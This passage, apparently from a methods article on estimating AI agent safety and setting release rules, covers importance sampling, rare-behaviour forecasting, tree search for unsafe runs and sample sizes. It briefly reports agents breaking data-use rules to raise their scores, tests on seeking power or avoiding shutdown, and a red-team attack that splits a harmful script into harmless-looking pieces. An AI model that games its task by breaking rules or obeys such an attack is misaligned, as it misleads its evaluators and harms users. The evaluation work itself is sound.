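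Each violation gets a smaller weight if the test made it more likely. This makes the estimate unbiased, as long as every violation that could occur after release could also occur in the test.

Suppose 1% of a shop's requests involve a confidential note about a supplier. The agent leaks the note in 10% of these requests and commits no other violations, so its violation rate v is 0.1%. On average, 500 ordinary runs would include five such requests and 0.5 leaks. The standard error of the estimated rate would be 0.14 percentage points, which is larger than the rate.

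If the shop makes half of its 500 test requests involve a note, it can expect 25 leaks. Each leak has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated leak rate is 25 × 0.02/500 = 0.1%, which is correct. The standard error is now about 0.02 percentage points. Ordinary testing would need about 28,000 runs to be as precise.

This gain depends on the shop knowing where the violations are. Only 250 of the 500 runs now test the other 99% of requests, and even if none of those runs has a violation, the violation rate for those requests could still be as high as 1.2%. A single violation among them would have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and raise the estimate by 0.4 points, to several times its previous value.

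In principle, an evaluator can also change how often the agent chooses particular words or actions. Each run's weight is then a product of one ratio per token. Over thousands of tokens, these products vary so much that a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) suggests importance sampling for single responses, using knowledge of what harmful outputs look like, but leaves testing it to future work.

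Security tests also make violations more common, but usually without known weights. In *ASEval*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and edit files on a user's computer, with 11 language models. They generated harmless conversations with working files and tools, then modified them to introduce a risk. In one kind of attack, the user asks the agent in each message to add a harmless-looking piece of code to a file, then asks it to run the complete script, which is harmful. A grader reads the whole run and decides whether the agent triggered the risk, refused, evaded the request or asked for clarification.

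The resulting suite has 2,254 test cases. Known attacks designed for chatbots triggered the risk in 22.9% of cases on average, and the attacks designed for agents in 47.4%. These are violation rates given an attack. At the 47.4% rate, attacks in one session out of 10,000 would add only about 0.005 percentage points to v. The 47.4% is useful for finding weaknesses, but converting it into a violation rate after release requires an estimate of how common attacks are.

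Running each test case several times can show whether violations are concentrated in a few cases or spread across many, which one run per case can't. Suppose 100 cases, run once each, produce 20 violations. These could come from 20 cases that always trigger the risk, or from all 100 cases triggering it 20% of the time. With five runs per case, the first possibility gives 20 cases with five violations and 80 with none. The second gives about 67 cases with at least one violation, and almost certainly none with five. The developer could fix the first problem by studying 20 cases, but the second would need a more general fix.

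### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues try to predict behaviour that hasn't yet appeared in testing. Two queries may both produce safe answers when a tester tries them once, although one has a violation probability of 1% and the other of one in a billion. The risk after release depends heavily on the highest of these probabilities, and with more users there will be more extreme queries. Their method has four steps:

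1. Estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries with at least this score) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the highest p among n queries.

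A straight line in these units means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 1%. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds twice more gives p = 4.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. The justification for extending the line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

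The method was tested on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mainly by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence in response to each query. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, it predicted the highest probability that would occur in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The simpler method gave a falsely reassuring prediction 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new one.

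In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under system prompts for different jobs. Predictions of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no tested prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not. This was only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

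None of these experiments used complete agent runs, and step 1 would take much more computation with them. With five runs per task, the observed violation rate on a task is either 0 or at least 20%, and a rate of 0 has no finite score. Measuring a probability near 0.1% takes thousands of runs on a single task. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the work by dropping queries that are clearly not among the ten riskiest, an approach that would also help with agents.

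The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries after release, so it can't predict the effect of a new kind of request. Developers can come closer to this by testing on realistic traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the internal traffic of its coding agent, Codex.

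### Searching the likely trajectories

Lin, Suri and colleagues (*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, 2026) argue that evaluators should search for unsafe runs rather than wait for them to occur. Their program, BOA, builds a tree of possible runs for one task. It extends each branch four tokens at a time, trying up to ten continuations, and samples a few short completions from each so that a model judge can rate how safe the branch looks. It explores widely at first, then concentrates on the branches that seem most likely to become unsafe. When a branch contains a tool call, BOA executes the call and continues from the result.

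The tree would grow without limit, so BOA drops branches that are too unlikely. The limit depends on length, because every long text has a tiny probability. The user chooses a fraction ε, and a run stays in the search only if it is at least ε times as probable as a typical run of the same length. If T is the set of runs that remain, the safety score is

$$\frac{\sum_{r\in T,\;r\text{ safe}}P(r)}{\sum_{r\in T}P(r)},$$

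the share of their total probability that belongs to safe runs.

Lin and colleagues tested four older open models on 72 tasks from an existing safety benchmark. On some tasks, all four models behaved safely when they always chose the most likely token. Llama-3.1 70B had an average safety score of 0.88 on those tasks, but a test with only one run of that kind per task would have given it a perfect score. For three of the models, the search used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs.

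However, the experiments compare BOA only with that single run, not with 10 to 20 random runs using the same total compute. If 12% of an agent's runs on a task were unsafe, ten random runs would include at least one unsafe run 72% of the time. The results therefore don't show that BOA's search reveals more unsafe behavior than repeated random runs would. The reported score is also, as described, the fraction of explored runs that were safe, without the probability weights in the definition. Because BOA is designed to explore unsafe branches, this fraction would tend to make an agent look less safe than it is, so the 0.88 is not an estimate of g.

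The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, a judge that makes no mistakes, and an environment that always responds to the same action in the same way. It also measures safety but not success.

An unsafe run that BOA finds is still useful, because the developer can study it and see how likely it was. Finding none is weaker evidence that the agent is safe. For example, an agent might be able to word the same leak in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of one in ten million. Together these would make up 0.1% of runs, but the search might discard each one as too unlikely.

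## Turning the estimate into a release rule

After estimating the safe success rate, a developer has to decide whether to release the agent. A release rule sets in advance which results lead to which decision. Because every estimate has sampling error, a developer following any rule will sometimes release a bad agent and sometimes reject a good one.

### Thresholds, bounds and comparisons

Take the earlier test with 100 tasks and five runs per task, and suppose the tasks are a random sample of what customers will ask. The current version of the agent has a safe success rate of 70%, and the developer doesn't want to release a version below 65%. Three rules could enforce this:

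- **Plain threshold:** release if the estimate is at least 65%.
- **Lower bound:** release if the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is at least 65%.
- **Paired comparison:** run both versions on the same tasks, and release if the difference (new minus current) minus 1.645 standard errors is at least −5 points. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority* test, with a margin of 5 points.

The estimate has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the lower-bound rule requires an estimate of about 71%. If the update changes every task's rate by about the same amount, the differences between tasks cancel in the paired comparison, and its standard error is only 1.9 points. Treating these standard errors as constant, the chances of release are:

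| True rate of the new version | Plain threshold | Lower bound | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 65% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 70% | 91% | 38% | 84% |
| 75% | Almost 100% | 85% | Almost 100% |

The plain threshold releases a version at the limit half the time. The lower-bound rule cuts this to 5%, but it rejects a version as good as the current one 62% of the time. The paired comparison also releases a version at the limit 5% of the time, but it rejects a version as good as the current one only 16% of the time.

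The paired comparison loses some of this advantage if the update helps on some tasks and hurts on others. If the developer only cares about those 100 tasks, the lower-bound rule does better: it would release the equally good version 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the paired comparison. Pairing then has no luck in the choice of tasks to cancel, and the comparison includes the run-to-run noise of two versions instead of one.

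A paired comparison also protects against changes in the test itself, as long as the developer reruns the current version. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns against comparing new results with a table from an old report, because tools and test environments change. If the current version now fails too, she recommends halting the release until someone finds out why.

A rule that blocks a release only after finding a significant drop can let a worse version through. If the two versions are tested on separate samples of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 5.3 points, and a version that is 5 points worse passes 76% of the time. With fewer tasks, it would pass even more often. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a regression as a new rate more than a margin δ below the old one, and requires statistical significance before declaring one. It avoids treating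 weak evidence as a pass by adding an "inconclusive" verdict.

In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the model Kimi showed no significant drop, but the lower bound on the difference was −0.050, too low to establish non-inferiority. In *Stateful CARS* (2026), four of six variants failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.10. The paper attributes the failures to the small number of tasks (15), which left the intervals wider than the margin, and not to evidence of harm.

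Small losses can also accumulate over several releases. In the example above, a version 2 points worse than the current one passes the paired comparison 47% of the time. Five such releases in a row would lower the rate by 10 points, although each stayed within the margin. A developer can prevent this by also comparing each new version with the same older one, or by setting a fixed minimum rate.

### Requiring every run to pass

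A stricter rule releases the agent only if all k runs pass. With one task and k = 5, this rule rejects an agent with a safe success rate of 0.95 about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵) and still accepts one with a rate of 0.80 about 33% of the time (0.80⁵).

Adding tasks solves the second problem but makes the first much worse. Over 20 such tasks, the 0.95 agent passes all 100 runs only 0.6% of the time. To have an even chance of passing them all, an agent would need a rate of about 0.993 on every task. Even a perfect agent has a 63% chance of being rejected if the grader wrongly fails 1% of good runs. Jarmak says that a large test set therefore needs either a very reliable grader or a stated number of allowed failures.

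Tolerating some failures distinguishes the two agents much better with the same runs. If the developer requires at least 90 passes out of 100, the 0.95 agent is accepted 99% of the time and the 0.80 agent 0.6% of the time. However, an agent that always fails one of the 20 tasks and always passes the other 19 would score 95 and be accepted, even if the task it fails is verifying a customer's identity.

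It seems best to require every run to pass on a few critical tasks, and to average the results on the rest. Jarmak recommends repeating a small set of tasks from a team's own work before each release, and choosing k according to how serious one failure would be. She acknowledges that the evidence for this is limited. τ-bench showed that repeated trials reveal inconsistency, but it did not test whether such a release rule predicts reliability after release.

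### Stability

The *stability* of a rule is the chance that repeating the whole evaluation gives the same verdict. If an agent passes with probability π, two independent evaluations both pass it with probability π² and both fail it with probability (1 − π)². They disagree with probability

$$2\pi(1-\pi),$$

which is highest, at one half, when π = 0.5.

Two evaluations of the version as good as the current one would disagree 16% of the time under the plain threshold, 47% under the lower bound and 27% under the paired comparison. A rule requiring all 100 runs to pass would be more stable for the 0.95 agent, with disagreement about 1% of the time, because it would nearly always reject that agent. Stability is therefore useful only in a rule that also has acceptable error rates.

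If a release rule compares the estimate directly with a threshold, an agent whose true rate is exactly at the threshold is about as likely to pass as to fail. Two evaluations of that agent will disagree about half the time, even with more data. More data does narrow the range of true rates for which verdicts are unstable. The lower-bound rule has the same instability at a higher true rate. In the example, its verdicts are least stable for an agent with a true rate of about 71%, and that rate moves towards 65% as the number of tasks increases.

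The developer can solve this by choosing a range in which either verdict is acceptable. They might decide that an agent at 65% or below should be rejected, that one at 75% or above should be released, and that mistakes between the two don't matter much. With a cutoff of 70%, an agent at either end of the range has a 9% chance of getting the wrong verdict, and using more tasks would reduce that chance. Verdicts on an agent at 70% would still vary between evaluations, but neither would be a serious mistake.

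*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make programs run faster, reports scores for eight agents in three rounds on the same tasks. If the release threshold were 25%, six agents would get the same verdict in every round. The verdict would change between rounds for Grok 4.6, which scored 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.9%, and for GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored 25.4%, 22.2% and 29.1%. Their averages, 26.2% and 25.6%, were the closest to the threshold.

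Repeating an evaluation on the same tasks can make a verdict look more reliable than it is. If the 100-task sample contains, by chance, 80 easy tasks instead of the expected 75, an agent whose true rate is exactly 70% would pass a 70% threshold in about 99.9% of repeats. If each repeat used a new sample of tasks, it would pass about half the time.

### The product alone or a separate safety limit

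Each of these rules can use the safe success rate q, but q can favour an agent that breaks rules more often. Suppose agent A has a success rate of 0.80, a safety rate of 0.99 and a safe success rate of 0.79. For agent B the figures are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86. In 1,000 runs, they would produce on average:

| | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Safe failures | Unsafe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
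| Agent A | 790 | 10 | 200 | 0 |
| Agent B | 860 | 90 | 40 | 10 |

B has the higher product, even though it breaks a rule in 100 runs compared with A's 10. Choosing B can be reasonable, because it also serves 70 more customers safely. Most shops would choose B if a violation meant forgetting to offer a receipt, but A if it meant sending one customer's address to another.

Levy and colleagues argue that an agent should need a high score on a single measure, Completion under Policy (their version of q), before anyone deploys it. Their main reason is that the score penalises excessive caution as well as recklessness, whereas an agent that refuses every request would meet a safety limit. A single number also leaves a developer less room to emphasise whichever figure looks best. But they also report a second measure, the Risk Ratio, which divides the number of violations of each type by the number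 of policies of that type.

The alternative is to maximise success while keeping violations below a limit. Yang and colleagues write this as

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}[S]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[U]\le\varepsilon,$$

where U is 1 if the agent proposes or carries out a forbidden action, and ε is the highest acceptable rate. They measure S only on authorised tasks, but U on all tasks. No amount of extra success can make up for exceeding the limit.

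They propose this as a goal for adjusting agents, but it also works as a rule for choosing between them. Among their 17 systems, an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed the most tasks that looked risky but were authorised, 90.2%. On tasks that looked routine but were not authorised, it was unsafe in 33.6% of runs. Kimi K3, which completed 58.7% of the authorised tasks, would be the choice under any limit from 0.5% to 33% on unsafe runs in the unauthorised tasks. A limit of 0.1% would leave only Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 40.4% of the authorised tasks.

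Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also keep safety separate. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety because an average can hide rare disasters. They treat any deterioration in safety as a matter of "hard constraints" instead.

Their separate safety score is still an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of a violation, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs. If the high-severity violation is deleting a company's database, few companies would consider the two agents equally safe.

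A rule against any deterioration would also block many harmless updates if applied literally. Suppose two versions each commit a safety violation in 1% of runs, and the developer runs each 500 times. The new version will show more violations than the old one about 44% of the time by chance. A safety limit therefore needs an allowance for sampling error, just as a limit on q does.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a release gate with a separate requirement for policy compliance, tested on sets of 60 support tickets. When the developers removed the main safety instructions from the prompt, compliance fell by 0.97 on one set and 0.93 on another, and the gate blocked the release. Another change improved ticket routing by 0.07 on one set but lowered compliance by 0.08, and the gate blocked that too. The same change also failed the gate on the other set, although compliance fell there by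 only 0.02, or about one ticket in 60, which could easily be chance.

A developer can combine the two approaches by requiring both a minimum q and a maximum violation rate. For example, the developer might release an agent only if the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is below 2%, which allows at most four violations in 500 independent runs. Agent B would almost never pass, but agent A, whose true violation rate is 1%, would pass only 44% of the time. The combined rule seems better than q alone where violations do real harm, but it needs a larger test to release agents like A reliably.

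### Weighting outcomes by cost

A developer could instead give each outcome a value. If a safe success is worth V and a violation costs L, the average value of a run is Vq − L(1 − g). B's advantage over A is 0.07V − 0.09L, so B is better only if L is less than about 0.78V. For example, if serving a customer properly is worth $10, B is better only if a violation costs less than about $7.78. Ranking agents by q alone amounts to setting L to zero, which treats a violation as no worse than a harmless failure.

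Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, use a similar calculation to compare additions to a customer-service agent. Their formula for the net value of an addition is

$$V\times\text{gain in success}+L\times\text{avoided false passes}-\text{added cost},$$

where a false pass is a run accepted as complete although its result was wrong. The additions included a written plan for each task and a final check by the agent's own model. When L was low, the plan was worth more because it raised success. When L was high, the check was worth more. On its own, the check avoided nearly as many false passes as the check and plan together (48.4 points compared with 49.8), at a twelfth of the added cost.

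The check rejected 61% of wrong results and 17% of correct ones. But it ran after the agent had acted, so catching a wrong result didn't always prevent a loss. For example, rejecting a mistaken refund didn't reverse it.

Running costs can also change the choice of agent. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) compared four agents on a later version of τ-bench by subtracting a cost penalty from each success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first until the penalty reached about 5 percentage points for each dollar a run cost, when o4-mini overtook it.

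Cost weighting makes the trade-off explicit and can account for severity if each kind of violation has its own L. But L is hard to choose. A shop can estimate the cost of a wrong refund from its accounts, but the cost of leaking a customer's medical details is much less clear, and a developer who wants to release an agent has a reason to choose a low figure. Calculating the break-even value of L seems more useful than choosing one. A developer who learns that B is better only if a violation costs less than $7.78 can often tell whether it does without knowing the exact cost. A fixed limit is easier to defend when the harm falls on people who never agreed to the trade-off.

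### Retesting and choosing among candidates

These error rates apply only if the developer runs the evaluation once. Suppose a rule has a 5% chance of releasing an agent exactly at the limit. If the developer repeats the evaluation until the agent passes, the chance of a pass within five tries is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With the plain threshold, the version with a true rate of 60% has a 9% chance of passing in one try and a 37% chance of passing at least once in five.

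Drug manufacturers face the same temptation. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007) calls the practice "testing into compliance" and cites a 1993 court case against Barr Laboratories as a warning. Under US regulations, a manufacturer must reject a finished drug that fails its specifications. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) says a laboratory should attribute a failing result to its own error only if an investigation clearly establishes that error. The laboratory should also document the investigation, and it should not finish an analysis it already expects to invalidate just to see the result.

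Agent developers could adopt much the same policy. They could discard an evaluation because the test server broke, but not because the score was disappointing. If they want more evidence after a failure, they should add the new runs to the old ones instead of replacing them, and the release rule should account for the extra look at the data.

An agent can be changed and tested again, unlike a batch of pills. Jarmak recommends repeating the full set of runs after any change, since the earlier passes belong to a different system. But each new version is another chance to pass by luck. If five versions are exactly at the limit and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is again 23%. Testing each version at the 1% level instead of 5% reduces this to about 5%.

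Choosing the best of several candidates also inflates its score. If a developer tests ten equally good versions on the same 100 tasks with five runs each, the highest score will be about 2 percentage points above their true rate on those tasks. Simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that privately testing ten variants raised the best score on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, by about 100 points. The paper also reports that submitting several variants can raise the best score even when the models are identical.

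The size of the effect depends on how similar the candidates' errors are. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, consider 27 variants, the number that Meta tested before one release of Llama 4. Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so in their scenarios the 27 variants inflate the best score only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. Since outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried before a published lead would lose statistical support. Of 394 gaps between neighbouring models on one leaderboard, 391 lacked that support even without any hidden selection.

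The simplest remedy is to choose a candidate with one set of runs and then apply the release rule to fresh runs on new tasks. Any lucky results that helped the candidate win then don't count toward the release decision. The first set of runs often won't identify a clear winner. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, requiring a difference of at least 2 points and an interval that excluded zero. The data were too imprecise to separate 39 of the pairs. In such cases a developer can reasonably choose the cheaper agent or the one with fewer violations.

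A release rule should remove unsafe candidates before comparing scores. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, and 10 of 312 runs broke the rules about which data they could use. Those ten runs had the seven highest scores among them, so choosing by score alone would have selected a run that broke the rules. Removing the violations lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best compliant result from three attempts still gave a better program than a single attempt. But comparing two agents using the same three-run samples put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

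## How many runs a stable decision needs

The number of runs a release rule needs depends on how small a difference the test must detect, what error rate is acceptable, and whether the claim covers a fixed set of tasks or everything customers might ask for. A developer can calculate the number in advance, or check the results after each run and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

### Calculating the number in advance

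The lower-bound rule releases an agent if its estimated rate of safe success is at least z_α standard errors above the threshold. An agent whose true rate is exactly at the threshold then passes with probability α, the false-pass rate. For a false-pass rate of 5%, z_α is 1.645.

The developer also wants a clearly better agent to pass most of the time. Suppose its true rate is d above the threshold, and it should pass with probability 1 − β, which statisticians call the *power* of the test. Its estimates centre on a point d above the threshold, and an estimate passes if it is at least z_α standard errors above the threshold. This happens often enough if d is at least z_α + z_β standard errors, where z_β is 0.842 for a power of 80%. So the requirement is

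$$\text{SE}\le\frac{d}{z_\alpha+z_\beta}.$$

With d = 3 percentage points, a 5% false-pass rate and 80% power, the standard error can be at most 3/2.487, or 1.21 points.

In the earlier example with 100 tasks, the within-task variance W was 0.09. If the tasks are fixed, the standard error with n runs per task is 3/√n points, so the developer needs 7 runs per task, or 700 in total, to detect d = 3 points. Comparing two versions on those tasks takes 13 runs per task for each version, or 2,600 in total, because the difference includes the noise from both. Halving d to 1.5 points requires about four times as many runs, or 25 per task for a single version.

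Verdicts are not very stable at 80% power. An agent 3 points above the threshold passes 80% of the time, so two evaluations of it disagree 32% of the time. Raising the power to 95% lowers the rate of disagreement to 9.5% but takes 11 runs per task instead of 7. Even then, verdicts will vary more for an agent closer to the threshold.

For a claim about the wider population of tasks, no number of runs on 100 tasks is enough. The luck of which tasks the evaluator drew contributes 3.5 points to the standard error by itself, so even unlimited runs could only detect a d of 8.6 points. The number of tasks has to satisfy

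$$M\ge\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{d^2}\left(B+\frac{W}{n}\right).$$

For d = 3 points, this gives about 1,440 tasks with one run each, or about 950 with five runs each. Adding more runs per task never reduces the number of tasks below about 825.

Comparing two versions on the same sample of tasks can take far fewer runs, because most of the between-task variance cancels. Miller's formula for this case replaces B with ω², the variance across tasks of the true difference between the two versions, and replaces W/n with the sum of the two versions' W/n terms. If an update changes every task's rate by the same amount, ω² is 0, and 13 runs of each version on each of 100 tasks are still enough.

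Suppose instead that the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, because the update helps on some tasks and hurts on others. The developer then needs either 40 runs of each version on each of the 100 tasks (8,000 runs in total) or one run of each version on about 1,300 tasks (2,600 runs). If the standard deviation is above about 12 points, 100 tasks are too few, no matter how many times the developer runs them.

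Miller's worked examples show the same limit. With 198 questions and plausible variances, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6. In another example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and he suggests new tests contain at least 1,000. Most agent benchmarks are smaller, including SWE-bench Verified with 500 tasks and Thinkingbox with 507.

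### New tasks or more repeats

Suppose the developer can afford R runs in total and wants to generalise to new tasks. With n runs per task there are R/n tasks, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{nB+W}{R}.$$

If tasks differ in their success rates, the standard error for a fixed total number of runs grows with the number of runs per task, n, so it is smallest with one run per task. In the example, 500 runs on 500 different tasks give a standard error of 2.05 points, while five runs on each of 100 tasks give 3.7 points.

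Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues prove this result in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), for a setting where new test cases take almost no effort to generate. They tested whether coding agents still fix a bug when the surrounding code looks different but behaves the same. Their program rewrites a code repository at random, for example by swapping the branches of an if statement or inserting code that never runs. For each of 54 bugs, they ran every agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten ones, 17,280 runs in total. The success rate fell by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was significant in 6 of 16 configurations.

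Most agent tasks are not free. Someone has to write the request, set up the database and check the grader. If a new task costs C_task and a run costs C_run, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to make about

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{task}}}{C_{\text{run}}}}$$

runs per task. With the variances in the example, a task that costs $50 to write and a run that costs $2, this is about four. Four runs on each of about 980 tasks would cost $57,000, compared with $75,000 for one run on each of 1,440 tasks. If writing a task costs no more than running it, one run per task is best.

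Repeats are also necessary for some purposes. A regression suite has a fixed set of tasks, so repeating them is the only way to measure performance on it more precisely. Repeats are also needed to estimate pass^k and to estimate W and B separately.

Claims about an individual task need the most repeats. With 20 runs on the original code and 20 on rewritten versions, Mahmud and colleagues could detect a change on a single bug only if it was roughly 25 points or more. Only 14 of their 432 single-bug comparisons were significant. A developer who needs to know that the agent reliably verifies a customer's identity should therefore repeat that task many more times than the others.

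### Estimates from published experiments

Bjarnason and colleagues used the spread in their 60,000 coding runs to calculate how many times a team should run a benchmark. Their formula for comparing two agents is

$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the overall score from one run of the benchmark to the next. They use z_{α/2} = 1.96 because their test looks for a difference in either direction. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, each agent needs this many runs:

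| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points (lowest observed) | σ = 1.5 points (median) | σ = 1.8 points (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A run here is one pass over all 500 problems, so detecting a 2-point difference at the median σ takes 9,000 attempts across the two agents, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36,000. A σ of 1.5 points on 500 problems implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, close to the 0.09 in the example.

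The entries are imprecise because each σ comes from only ten scores. If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 95% interval for the true value runs from about 1.0 to 2.7. The number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference could then be from 5 to 30. Calculating the noise from the results on each problem would narrow this range considerably. The table also treats the 500 problems as fixed, so its entries apply to finding the better agent on SWE-bench Verified, not on software problems in general.

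In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured how small samples affect an agent's score. They had the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next control simulated robot arms and ran it 50 times on each of 54 task variants. Its overall score, with partial credit, was 34.59 out of 100. They then drew smaller samples from these attempts 10,000 times. With six attempts per variant, 95% of the scores fell between 30.65 and 38.51. The first six recorded attempts per variant gave 36.55, about 2 points above the score from all 50.

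This range implies a standard error of about 2.1 points, after a small correction for drawing from a pool of only 50. With that much noise, comparing two such agents at d = 3 points, with a 5% false-pass rate and 80% power, would take about 38 attempts per variant.

The paper's main results use six attempts per task. In these results, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 31.39 without depth measurements, which the paper presents as surpassing GPT-6 Astra's published score of 28.97 in a different scaffold. If the noise is similar, the 2.4-point gap is little more than one standard error of Qwen's score alone, so it is weak evidence that Qwen's setup is better. GPT-6 Astra scored 51.90 in the same scaffold as Qwen, a 20-point lead that is far too large for noise to explain.

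Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that about five runs per configuration are enough to compare configurations of a scientific coding agent. Their measure is the *reliability* of an average, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between configurations. For a single run this is the intraclass correlation ρ, and for the average of n runs it is

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Five runs give a reliability of 0.81 with the correlation of 0.46 for genuine attempts. It takes seven runs to reach 0.8 with the correlation of 0.39 for all finished runs. These figures apply to sorting hundreds of configurations that differ widely, so they don't show that five runs can detect a 3-point gap between two similar agents. Wiedmann and colleagues note that the interval for any single configuration remained wide.

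### Adapting the numbers with a pilot

These experiments measured success or partial credit, not the joint rate of success and safety, which can be noisier. The refund agent succeeded in 8 of its 10 runs, which implies a variance of about 0.16 per run, but it succeeded safely in only 6, which implies 0.24. Choosing the number of runs based on success alone would therefore give only two-thirds of the runs this task needs. In an extreme case, an agent that always succeeds but breaks a rule in 30% of runs on every task would have a within-task variance of zero for success and 0.21 for safe success.

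The developer can estimate the right variances from a small pilot, for example by picking 30 tasks at random, running the agent four times on each, and grading each run for both success and safety. As before, the average of q̂_i(1 − q̂_i) × 4/3 estimates W, and the variance of the q̂_i across tasks, minus W/4, estimates B. Both estimates then go into the formulas above. If tasks come in related groups, Miller recommends drawing whole groups for the pilot.

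In the 100-task example, these 120 runs would typically give an estimate of W between 0.07 and 0.11, so the developer would plan 5 to 8 runs per task, when the right number is 7. Planning for the high end is safer. The pilot runs can count towards the final total if the developer uses them only to set the number of runs. If the developer stops after the pilot because the score is good, the stated false-pass rate no longer applies.

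Without a pilot, the developer can use a guess at q to set an upper limit on W, which can't exceed q(1 − q). For q = 0.7 the limit is 0.21, which would mean 15 runs per task on the 100 fixed tasks. With one run on each new task, a guess at q is enough, because B and W always add up to q(1 − q).

### Testing one run at a time

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs if the agent is obviously good or bad. In the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the evaluator checks the evidence after every run and stops when it is strong enough.

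Suppose the developer wants to reject an agent whose safe success rate is 0.80 and release one whose rate is 0.90. The developer accepts a 5% chance of releasing the 0.80 agent (α = 0.05) and a 10% chance of rejecting the 0.90 agent (β = 0.10). A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 109 runs.

Wald's test keeps a running total that measures how much better a rate of 0.90 explains the results than a rate of 0.80 does:

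- A safe success adds ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.118.
- Any other run subtracts ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693.
- The developer releases the agent if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) = 2.89.
- The developer rejects it if the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.25.

Testing continues between the two limits. An agent is released after 25 runs if it never fails, 32 if it fails once, and 39 if it fails twice, because each failure offsets about six passes. An agent that fails four of its first eight runs is rejected.

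The total is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and a total of 2.89 means the results are 18 times as likely for a 0.90 agent as for a 0.80 agent. Every sequence of results that ends in release is therefore at most 1/18 as likely for the 0.80 agent. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences shows that the 0.80 agent passes at most 1/18 of the time, or 5.6%, and in practice close to 5%. Unlike the error rate of an ordinary test, this limit holds even though the developer checks the results after every run.

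Wald's approximation gives an average test length of about 65 runs for the 0.90 agent and 45 for the 0.80 agent. The real averages are slightly higher because the total usually overshoots the limits. The average is greatest, at about 80 runs, for an agent with a success rate near 0.855, between the two rates, and such an agent may get either verdict. Any single test can run well past 109 runs, so the developer should set a maximum in advance and treat a test that reaches it as not passed.

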